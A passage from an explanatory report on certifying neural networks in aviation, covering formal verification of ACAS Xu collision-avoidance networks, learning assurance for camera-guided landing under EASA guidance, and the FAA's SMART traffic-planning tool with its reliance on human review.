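| Three other checks for consistent advice within a region | 1 for each | All proved | 83 hours |

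The completed runs took about ten days of computing in total. That is slow, but no amount of simulation could have given this kind of result.

The counterexample that followed a weak left turn was a real error, because the network's output differed from the table it was meant to copy, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 counterexamples to the second property turned out to be acceptable behaviour, which meant the engineers had written the wrong property. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away.

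Katz and colleagues also checked, at five points, whether small changes to the inputs could change the network's advice. The size of change that the network could tolerate differed from point to point. Each result covers only inputs close to the chosen point. They could prove that small changes would not alter the advice for all inputs at once only on small networks.

### Why verification is hard

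Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

A network can be built to contain a logic puzzle, which gives an idea of why. Suppose the puzzle has several true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For this condition, let t = a + b + (1 − c). Then

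1 − max(0, 1 − t)

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network adds up these results, and the total equals the number of conditions only if the inputs solve the puzzle. To stop it from cheating with values such as one half, a second output adds up x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x. This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between, so the engineer requires the second output to be zero.

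Checking whether the first output can reach its maximum now also settles whether the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind, including those that no known method has solved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 100 test networks built in much this way. Half of the puzzles have solutions, and the organisers know which, so they can catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

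NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. A tool could still be fast on the networks people want to use, and the tools have become much faster.

### What current verifiers can handle

The best verifiers now replace each unit's bend with straight lines that lie above and below it. In the small example, the number entering each unit runs from −1 to 1, and over that range max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Substituting 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x for z gives upper bounds of x and 1 − x for the two units. These add up to 1, so the verifier proves y ≤ 1 without splitting. On larger networks the bounds are usually looser and the verifier must still split, but it has far fewer cases to check and can work through many at once on a graphics processor.

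Researchers compare their verification tools every year at VNN-COMP, which still includes 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, based on the original ten properties. Some of these questions once took days to answer, and runs on a few never finished. Kaulen and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds per question.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 competition tested thirteen tools from eleven teams on 3,618 questions about 553 networks. α,β-CROWN, which uses the straight-line method, won in both 2025 and 2026. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

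VGG-16 is in the competition as a challenge, and its inclusion does not show that any verifier has solved it. The properties to be proved are also much narrower than those Reluplex checked for ACAS Xu. Each concerns whether slightly changing some of the pixels in a particular photograph could change its label. Even proofs of all 18 properties would cover only small variations on the chosen photographs. An engineer can describe "intruder close and straight ahead" as a range of distances and angles, but nobody can describe "a picture of a runway" as a range of pixel values, so systems that land aircraft by camera need other evidence.

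A network's type, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. Transformers, which include today's language models, combine their inputs in ways that are harder to bound than a ReLU. α,β-CROWN's developers contributed two image transformers, which they cut down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each to make them verifiable. These networks label only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly. In the verification questions about them, each colour value can change by one step in 255.

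A proof can also be wrong because the program that produced it has a bug. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a right answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. One set of questions contains only false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that claims to have proved one of them probably has a bug. SobolBox, which came twelfth, searches by sampling, and its developer acknowledges that it can report that a property holds without having proved it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent. Its score suggests that it is usually right, but somebody would have to verify the tool itself before it could be used in aviation.

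Rounding is a more basic problem, because proofs are about exact numbers and computers round them. Two programs can run the same network on the same input and get slightly different answers, and close to a boundary the difference can decide whether a property holds. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues said that their safeguards against accumulated error did not guarantee a correct result. For this reason, the VNN-COMP organisers tightened their rules for checking counterexamples in 2026, but they could settle borderline cases only by naming one program as the reference.

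### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Every proof described so far covers a single use of the network, in which it takes in a set of numbers and outputs one advisory. Engineers call this open-loop verification. In flight, the network and the aircraft form a closed loop, because the drone's turn changes the inputs the network uses for its next advisory a second later. A proof that the network advises a turn when the intruder is straight ahead doesn't establish that the turn will be sharp enough, or that the next advisory won't reverse it.

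Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the whole loop was safe. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and a drone that followed every advisory immediately. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

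They worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million small groups, according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier for a given advisory to bring them there. Then they checked whether the networks would have issued that advisory. If not, they discarded that history. Otherwise, they went back another second. A history that reached a separation of more than 60,760 feet, about ten nautical miles, covered a complete encounter, from before the system first reacts to the collision. If they discarded every history before it reached that separation, the system was safe.

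To make the check possible, Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the networks. Each step then had a limited number of possible inputs, so they could run the network on every one. This avoids the difficulties of verification and works for a network of any size or type, as long as it has few input variables.

The search usually found a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one, a fast intruder approached a slow drone, and the networks issued a turn command as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone didn't get clear in time. In a more worrying encounter, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back in. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision,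 just as the intruder passed directly behind the drone and its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Ordinary testing would have caught some of these cases and missed others. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number the developers had used. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch contained about 17 collisions. With the aircraft converging vertically, it contained 0.07 on average, so most batches would have found none. The random tests also never found collisions at the more extreme speeds that the backward search had found. The usual measure of such a system compares the number of near collisions with and without it. Since a system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few, this measure could also miss the encounter in which the networks turned the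 drone into danger.

Bak and Tran did prove safety in one case. Under their assumptions, the version with rounded inputs never collides if the drone flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles an hour, faster than an airliner cruises. When they allowed speeds down to 950 feet per second, they found another collision.

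Both results assume a perfect sensor and an intruder that flies straight. A real system must handle these easy conditions as well as harder ones, so a collision in the easy conditions is evidence that the system is unsafe, but a proof of safety there doesn't cover noisy sensors or an intruder that turns. Extending the proof would mean modelling those too, and a proof about a system with wider effects would need a model of much more of the world, which the UK's Safeguarded AI programme aims to build.

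General tools for closed-loop proof exist, but they work on a small scale. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison in which four tools attempted twelve problems. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's speed, and the tools try to prove that it keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down. The tools can assume that each car's starting speed is known to within 0.2 metres per second. Another problem uses a simplified collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. Its networks have 100 units each, compared with 300 in those of ACAS Xu.

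### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

Engineers can use the original table to overcome some of these limits. If they know the inputs for which a network's answers differ from the table's, they can store the table's answers for those inputs and use the network for the rest. Damour and colleagues proposed this for ACAS Xu in 2021. Christensen and colleagues call the combination a safety net.

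In flight, the system first checks whether the current situation is in the list of stored exceptions. If it is, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network. This method can make a poor network as correct as a good one, but the poor network needs a longer list and so saves less memory.

The 2021 version divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes, with the speeds of both aircraft fixed. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network gave only advisories consistent with the table. Any box without a proof went on the list, even if the network might have been correct for that box. The verifier's weakness therefore increased memory use but did not reduce safety. The two best designs agreed with the table about 95 per cent of the time.

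Christensen and colleagues replaced the boxes with a simpler check. They ran each network on every entry in its part of the table and stored the entries it got wrong. Their horizontal system has 40 networks with 53,792 entries each, and their vertical one has nine with about 4 million each. That makes nearly 39 million checks, which a computer can easily run. The best networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries. With the stored exceptions added, the horizontal system took up almost a thousandth of the table's space and the vertical one less than a tenth, and both agreed with the table on every entry.

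The network was trained and tested on the same data. Developers normally hold back some data to test whether a network has learned a general pattern or only memorised its examples, but this network was meant to memorise the table, which already contained every case it had to answer.

The simpler check tests only the entries in the table, so it misses the situations between them, which the boxes covered. The horizontal table has 41 values for the intruder's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and at the table's maximum range of 56,000 feet, two neighbouring entries describe positions almost 9,000 feet apart. For the guarantee to hold in flight, the system has to round each measurement to an entry in the table, as Bak and Tran did. Rounding makes the advice coarser, so the designers would have to show that it is still good enough.

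A network can agree with the table and still fail to avoid a collision. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table, so their work doesn't show which collisions came from errors in copying it. Those linked to the jump in bearing from −180 to 180 degrees probably did. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump explains part of the higher error rate in their horizontal networks, and suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which change smoothly all the way round. But if the table reacts too late to a fast intruder, a perfect copy will too, so engineers would still need a closed-loop proof for the finished system.

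### The Simplex pattern

A safety net is a special case of a control engineering design called the Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex method inside Reluplex. The design combines a capable but unverified controller, a verified fallback, and a switch between them. The switch allows each action by the capable controller only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise, the fallback takes over before the action happens.

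Suppose a learned controller flies a drone towards a fence at 10 metres per second. The drone can brake or accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, and the switch checks ten times a second. If the learned controller accelerates as hard as possible until the next check, the drone will cover 1.025 metres and reach 10.5 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes v²/2a = 10.5²/10 = 11.025 metres. The switch can therefore leave the learned controller in charge while the fence is more than 12.05 metres away, and must brake at that distance. The proof depends on the brakes, the distance sensor and the switch, not on the network, so it still holds however often the network is retrained.

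The pattern works best when the fallback has a reliable way to reach safety. A small drone near a fence can stop and hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft with an intruder approaching can't, and whether a given turn will avoid a collision depends on what the intruder does. The switch also has to act early enough for the fallback to work, but not so often that the learned controller is rarely in control. A designer who is unsure about the brakes or the wind has to leave a larger margin, and so loses some of the performance the learned controller was meant to provide.

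Collision avoidance suits a safety net because it has few enough inputs for a computer to check the whole grid, and each entry in the table has a known right answer. Christensen and colleagues held two speeds fixed. Varying both, with a dozen values for each, would multiply the horizontal system's checks by 144, to about 310 million, which is still practical. A colour photograph of the size VGG-16 uses contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so no computer could list every possible photograph, and there is no table of correct answers for them.

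## Camera-guided landing: certifying a system by its training data

In good weather, a pilot lands by looking at the runway. A camera-guided landing system gives part of that job to a neural network, which marks the runway's corners in pictures from a camera on the aircraft. A computer then calculates the camera's position by comparing the marked corners with their known locations on a map.

The network has to place the corners very precisely. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide, and that an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position hundreds of metres out. In a rough calculation using only the width, a runway that looks 10 pixels wide from 5 kilometres would look 9 pixels wide from about 5.6 kilometres,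 so a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by more than 500 metres.

To train a network to find a runway, the developer collects pictures, marks the runway's corners in each, and trains the network to reproduce the marks. There is no table of correct answers like the one for collision avoidance, and nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels, because it can be pale concrete or dark asphalt, wet or dusty, clear or half hidden by haze. A regulator therefore has to judge the pictures as well as the finished network.

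The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term learning assurance for evidence that the data, training and testing were sound enough for the intended use. An early version came from a project with the Swiss company Daedalean that used visual landing as its test case. The two published the results in March 2020. Developers of ordinary aviation software follow a V-shaped plan, writing ever more detailed requirements down one side and testing against each of them up the other. EASA's plan is shaped like a W because it adds a second V for the data and the training.

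Low sun on a wet runway is a good test of this process because it is rare, hard for a camera to handle and easy to overlook.

### Defining the operating domain

The developer begins by listing the distances, approach angles, runway surfaces, weather and light that the operating domain will include. Wet asphalt reflects sunlight like a mirror, at the angle at which it arrives. An aircraft on a normal approach sees the runway from about 3 degrees above the horizontal, so the glare is worst when the sun is straight ahead and about 3 degrees above the horizon. The sun is rarely in that position. In Zurich around the equinox, the rising sun takes only about 12 minutes to climb from 2 degrees to 4, and on most days of the year it is well to one side of any particular runway when it is that low.

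A developer who listed sun heights from 0 to 90 degrees and runways both dry and wet would have included this situation without ever considering it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, observed that experts can often give the range of each condition, but find it almost impossible to state in advance how conditions affect one another when something as complex as weather is involved. They proposed deriving the domain from recorded data instead. Each record gets a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 at the recorded conditions and falls towards 0 as conditions become less similar. If the curves give a new situation the values α₁, α₂ and so on, its overall score is

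1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ)

The situation belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. For example, two records that each give it 0.6 produce a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. This method captures combinations of conditions that occur in practice, including ones no expert thought of. But a record of a landing at sunrise after rain shows only that aircraft encounter those conditions, not that the network works in them.

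The developer can then exclude the glare from the domain or keep it in. Excluding it would affect few flights, and the aircraft can calculate the sun's position from the time and its own location. It is harder to know whether the runway is wet, since it may have rained after the airport's last weather report. If the developer keeps the glare in, she needs pictures of it.

### Showing that the data cover it

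Suppose she divides the glare conditions into 8 heights of the sun, 10 bearings, 3 degrees of wetness, 3 runway surfaces and 10 distances. That makes 7,200 combinations, and 30 pictures of each would come to 216,000. She shows coverage by checking that every combination has enough pictures, but this check can't detect a condition missing from her list. For example, a scratched camera window scatters low sunlight across the whole picture. If nobody thought to list scratches, the data can cover every combination without including a single picture taken through a scratched window.

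EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project worked on methods for this step and later ones. It dealt with whether data are complete and representative, whether a model generalises beyond its training examples, and whether it is robust (EASA, 2026). Complete data include every relevant condition, while representative data include each condition about as often as it occurs in service. One collection can't easily be both. If glare affects one landing in 10,000, a representative set of a million pictures will have only about 100 with glare. The developer therefore needs a representative set to estimate the overall error rate, and a separate set with many more glare pictures to test that hazard.

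EASA's *First public deliverable for Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project* announced a 260-page report whose main results included the first version of a general framework. EASA was counting on MLEAP to help complete its guidance, which listed objectives for developers but did not yet give a full set of accepted ways to meet them. For each landing system, the developer and the regulator still have to agree on how many pictures with glare are enough.

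### Training, and testing on unseen pictures

To train the network, the developer must choose how heavily to penalise large errors. If the penalty were the square of the error, an error of 40 pixels would count 25 times as much as one of 8 pixels, and a few pictures that the network could not get right could dominate the training. Valentin and colleagues used a penalty that grows less steeply above 8 pixels, which reduces the factor from 25 to 9. They found this necessary because the runway was partly hidden in some of their pictures. But glare also hides parts of a runway and causes large errors, so this penalty, though sensible, makes the training respond less to glare.

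The developer then tests the network on pictures that played no part in training. Neighbouring frames from one approach are nearly identical, so she should hold back whole approaches, and preferably whole airports. She counts an error whenever the network puts a corner too far from its true position. To judge how close the error rate in her test is to the true one, she can use a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent pictures, the chance that the two rates differ by more than ε is at most

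2e^(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for n gives the number of pictures she needs:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose she wants to know the error rate to within 0.1 percentage points (ε = 0.001), with at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong (δ = 10⁻⁶). Then

n ≥ ln(2,000,000) / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 14.51 / 0.000002 ≈ 7.3 million

If she counts one picture per landing to keep the pictures independent, she needs more than two months of the world's commercial flights, which Valentin and colleagues put at about forty million a year. Making the estimate ten times as precise would take a hundred times as many pictures. If the network made no errors on the original number of pictures, the 3/t rule, with t counted in pictures, would give a tighter bound, putting its error rate below about 4 in 10 million with 95 per cent confidence. But a network that has to find runways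 in haze will make some errors.

Even a test this large reveals little about how the network performs in glare. With glare in one landing in 10,000, the test includes about 730 glare pictures, too few to change the overall error rate noticeably even if the network fails on all of them. If the developer calculates a separate error rate for those pictures, with the same δ, the formula gives a margin of about 10 percentage points.

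The bound fails if real landings differ from the sample. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, points out that statistical guarantees depend on assumptions about the sampling and apply only to the configuration tested. If all the pictures came from dry airports in summer, even 7 billion of them would guarantee nothing about a wet runway in November. Formal verification can't fill this gap, because for pictures it covers only small changes to particular photographs.

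### Checking the installed version

The network used in flight differs slightly from the one that passed these tests. To make a network run fast enough on a small computer, engineers often convert its numbers to a less precise format, and they choose the format's range by running sample pictures through the network. If none of the samples has strong glare, the largest values that glare produces may fall outside that range, and the converted network will cut them off. It could then fail in flight on pictures that the original network handled in the laboratory.

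The developer therefore has to repeat the tests, including those with glare pictures, on the aircraft's hardware. She should also use the camera the aircraft will carry, because its automatic exposure may darken the runway when the sun is in the frame.

### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

In service, the system needs to detect when it has left its operating domain. Valentin and colleagues identify three things to monitor under EASA's guidance: the network's input, its output, and its internal representation of the scene. To monitor the input, the aircraft can compare measured conditions, such as the sun's position, with the domain's limits. To monitor the output, it can check whether the four corners form a possible runway shape, or run several separately trained networks and compare their outputs.

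These checks can all miss a dangerous picture. If the developer included low sun and wet runways in the domain, the input check raises no alarm in those conditions. Several networks trained on the same pictures may all mistake the same bright streak for a runway edge. A detector that learns what unfamiliar pictures look like might do better, but Christensen, Köster and colleagues left such detectors out of their method because each would need its own training, assurance and operating domain.

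An alarm also helps only if a person or another system can take over. Sun glare that blinds the camera may well blind the pilot too, since both are facing the sun. Radio or satellite guidance would be a better backup here because sunlight does not affect it.

Monitoring also tests the earlier assumptions. If aircraft report glare on one landing in 1,000 instead of the assumed one in 10,000, the developer's sample was not representative, and the error rate she calculated from it was wrong.

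### Reading the network's internal features

In a May 2026 study, Valentin and colleagues at Stanford University examined the internal representation, for which developers have the fewest tools. They used interpretability, a set of methods for working out what the numbers inside a network represent, to find out whether a landing network relies on the runway itself or on incidental features of the pictures, such as haze and colour.

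They trained a network on LARDv2, a collection of runway pictures from the X-Plane flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. The network divides each picture into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and turns each square into 384 numbers. A final layer uses these numbers to locate the four corners. The researchers gave this layer only about 1,500 adjustable numbers, too few to do much computation, so what the network had learned about runways had to be in the 384 numbers for each square.

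On test pictures, the median error was 1.9 pixels, which Valentin and colleagues consider typically acceptable for calculating the aircraft's position. The mean was 4.4 pixels because a minority of errors were much larger, many of them on runways that were partly hidden or out of the frame.

Each of the 384 numbers usually means little by itself. A feature such as a painted marking tends to correspond to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all 384. An algorithm therefore searched for 512 directions, d₁ to d₅₁₂, that could approximate the numbers z for any square as

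z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

with at most eight of the x values different from zero. This captured more than 90 per cent of the variation.

The researchers then sorted the directions into content and style by comparing how often each was active in the four sources of pictures. For example, a direction active in 5 per cent of the squares from every source probably responds to something all runways share. A direction active in 20 per cent of the simulator's squares and in none from the other sources has the same average, but probably responds to the simulator's graphics. For each direction, they divided the standard deviation of the four frequencies by their mean, which gives 0 in the first example and about 1.7 in the second. They counted the half with the lower values as content and the rest as style. Among the directions they inspected, those in the content half responded to threshold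 markings, tarmac edges and horizons.

To measure how much the final layer relied on each direction, the researchers multiplied the direction's influence on that layer by its average activity. Content directions accounted for 82 per cent of the total, though the study's abstract says "almost all". A second network, which started from random numbers instead of a model already trained on other images, scored 80 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. But its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first network. A good network may need to rely on content, but the two scores were too close to show which network was better.

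Valentin and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether enough runway features are active in a picture, so that the system can discard its answer if they are not. The monitor needs only 34 of the 512 directions, about 78 per cent of which are content directions. They tested it on ordinary pictures and on pictures cropped so that all four corners of the runway were outside the frame. Given one of each, the monitor scored the ordinary picture higher 96 per cent of the time.

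That figure describes how well the monitor ranks pictures. Before using the monitor in a safety case, a developer would also need to know how often it accepts a picture without a runway at a chosen setting. If the scores for the two kinds of picture followed bell curves of equal width, the monitor, set to reject only 1 per cent of good pictures, would accept about 44 per cent of those without a runway. The real curves may have other shapes.

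The test also covered missing runways but not glare. On a wet runway in low sun, the corners are still in the picture but the markings may be hard to see. The monitor might detect that the features for the markings are inactive, or a bright reflection with straight edges might activate the same features as a real runway edge. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that if all four sources share something, such as clear skies, their method will misclassify features tied to it as content. They also left for later a test that switches off individual directions to see whether the network's answers change. A change would be stronger evidence that the network uses those directions.

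### The rules in October 2026

A developer can already apply for approval of a neural network, one project at a time. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, meaning an extra requirement for a novel design, and is based on the rules for small aeroplanes. It requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the agency's machine-learning guidance.

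General rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers AI that assists people or works with them, and models that learn from labeled or unlabeled examples. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA left reinforcement learning, knowledge-based methods, and hybrid and generative AI for later.

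The specifications are generic, so EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit them into the rules for each part of aviation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal.

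In June, EASA (2026) released a draft extending its guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The comment period ended on 12 August. Developers of a landing system trained by reinforcement learning can therefore consult the draft, but EASA's proposed rules do not yet cover such a system.

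Two engineering bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that sets out a development process in more detail. Aviation grades software from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where it could be catastrophic. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented a draft that covered software only up to level C, and only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It left out information security and human factors. Tan describes the standard as still a draft in October 2026. When last checked, it was due on 31 December 2026.

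The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to build its policy up from individual products. A speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* contrasted this with "trying to regulate every possibility up front". On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on any subject. The agency may still be working on some, but for now an applicant has to agree with it directly on much of the evidence needed for a learned system.

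### Whether any system has passed

No regulator is publicly known to have certified a learned vision system for a safety-related job on a civil aircraft. Daedalean appears to have come closest with PilotEye, which uses cameras to detect other aircraft, not runways, and warns the pilot. A roadmap on a Daedalean website put level C approval of both traffic detection and landing guidance in 2023, and level B approval of emergency automatic landing in 2024.

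In June 2025, AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported that European and US regulators had completed two of the four audits for traffic detection, and that certification was expected at the end of the year. In October, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, said PilotEye was still going through certification. No public announcement of approval has followed. In January 2026, Destinus (2026) announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs, to work on defence as well as civil aviation.

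Approval of PilotEye would set a precedent for learned vision, but it would not settle whether a system that lands the aircraft could be approved. If PilotEye misses another aircraft, the pilot or other equipment may still detect it. A system that flies the landing itself leaves less chance to correct an error, so Daedalean's roadmap put it at level B, which the draft standard does not cover.

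## Air traffic planning in the United States: AI that advises and people who decide

A learned system may need less proof of its own reliability if a person checks everything it proposes. The FAA relies heavily on this idea for SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), software that uses machine learning to help plan air traffic. The agency began using it on 21 September 2026 at the three airports that serve Washington (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). SMART makes recommendations, and people accept or refuse them. The safety this adds depends on how often they notice bad advice.

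### What SMART does

Controllers watch individual aircraft and tell pilots when to turn, climb or descend to keep the aircraft a safe distance apart. Traffic managers estimate how many flights an airport or a stretch of airspace can handle in the coming hours, and delay or reroute flights when a storm reduces that number. Phillip Buckendorf runs Air Space Intelligence, the company that built SMART. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, he said that SMART is a tool for traffic managers and that controllers still keep aircraft apart.

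The SMART software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. It predicts where there will be too many flights and recommends different routes or departure times. For example, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers* that it might detect a conflict between schedules 45 days ahead, which planners could resolve by moving some flights by five or ten minutes. On the day of a flight, it can suggest a way around bad weather. The FAA credits it with saving 42 minutes on one flight from Tampa to Dallas, according to Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*.

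A recommended reroute goes first to the FAA's national command center, which can forward it to the local air traffic facility. Even if the facility accepts it, the airline can refuse, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). Delta told the newspaper that Atlanta-area facilities had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations.

The $875 million usually quoted for SMART also covers Flow Management Data and Services, a system that will replace the command center's old traffic software. The FAA announced in June that Air Space Intelligence would build this system as well as SMART. The contract for both runs for 12 years.

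### The evidence since the launch

The FAA planned to evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it nationwide. The agency added Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville in October. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, it extended the tool to all 22 centers that handle traffic between airports. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that airlines and others had asked to try it on more routes, and that the agency was still validating it. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, a congressman asked him which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that a safety officer was part of the project and that SMART runs separately from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmarks.

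The results made public so far concern time and fuel. The FAA's chief technology officer told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that SMART has rerouted more than 200 flights, saving an average of about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. We can infer little about safety from these figures. Even if none of 200 reroutes had caused a problem, the 3/t rule, with t as the number of reroutes, would let us conclude only that fewer than 1.5 per cent of reroutes cause one.

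The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a "planning layer" but gives no test results. Officials say they tested the tool in phases and trained employees before expanding it (Davis, *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*). In a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), members of Congress disputed that the public has enough evidence. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation, and that some frontline workers had learned of the launch only days before or not at all. They also asked whether the FAA had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI. Federal policy puts traffic control systems in that class, and requires agencies to test them before use, train their operators and obtain an independent review.

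In another letter on 24 November, two dozen House Democrats called SMART "largely untested" and said they had still received no substantive proof that it had been properly validated. They also cited a nearly five-hour nationwide halt to flights on 13 November. The halt raises the question of how traffic managers would work if SMART went down, but it is not evidence that SMART failed. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* attributes it to an FAA telecommunications problem.

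On the day SMART launched, Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called on the FAA to suspend it. He said he had learned that controllers had not helped design it or been trained on it, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. By 2 October, a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries, Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. But a week later Beyer helped lead the call for a pause. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that he asked for feedback from controllers and "independently verified testing".

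The controllers' union said in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that it could not speak to SMART's effect on controllers because it had no part in the design, testing or implementation. It has neither endorsed SMART nor called it unsafe. The airlines' trade association, however, called SMART one of the FAA's boldest initiatives in decades, and the heads of United and Delta also praised it. Airlines can judge well whether SMART saves time and fuel, since they pay for both, but they see less of how new routes affect controllers' workload.

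### What a human check is worth

Buckendorf told KUNR that the machine never makes a decision and that its users are "the decider". This matters most for controllers, who can use equipment that runs independently of SMART to separate two aircraft if a bad plan puts them on converging paths. An error in SMART is therefore much less likely to cause a collision than an error in a system that steers aircraft.

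The traffic manager who reviews the plan is a less certain safeguard. As with the doctor who checks a computer's advice, safety depends on the combined error rate of the person and the software. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong and she catches 90 per cent of the errors, she accepts one bad recommendation in every 1,000 she reviews. If months of good advice lead her to check less carefully and she catches only 50 per cent, she accepts five. To restore the original combined rate, the developer would have to reduce the software's errors to one in 500, which might make her trust it even more.

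At 58 recommendations a day, the number Delta gave for Atlanta, the change would mean a bad plan about every three and a half days instead of every 17. The figures for accuracy and catch rate are invented. To calculate real ones, the FAA would need to know which recommendations were wrong. The eight refusals in Atlanta don't show which ones were, because all 58 recommendations could have been sound and the refusals needless, or ten could have been bad and at least two got through.

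Several people also review SMART's recommendations. If three reviewers each caught 90 per cent of errors independently, only one recommendation in 100,000 would be both wrong and accepted. But the reviewers may all be using the same forecast, and each may assume that someone else has checked it. An airline's own planning software may not provide an independent check either, because Alaska Airlines and other carriers use Flyways, a similar tool that Air Space Intelligence also built.

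### Why people miss the machine's mistakes

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they can't work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge noted that even motivated people struggle to watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour.

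Taking over is harder still, because an operator who seldom does the job by hand loses skill at it and has a poorer sense of what is going on when she has to step in. That usually happens when conditions are unusual, so she may need more skill than she did before automation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

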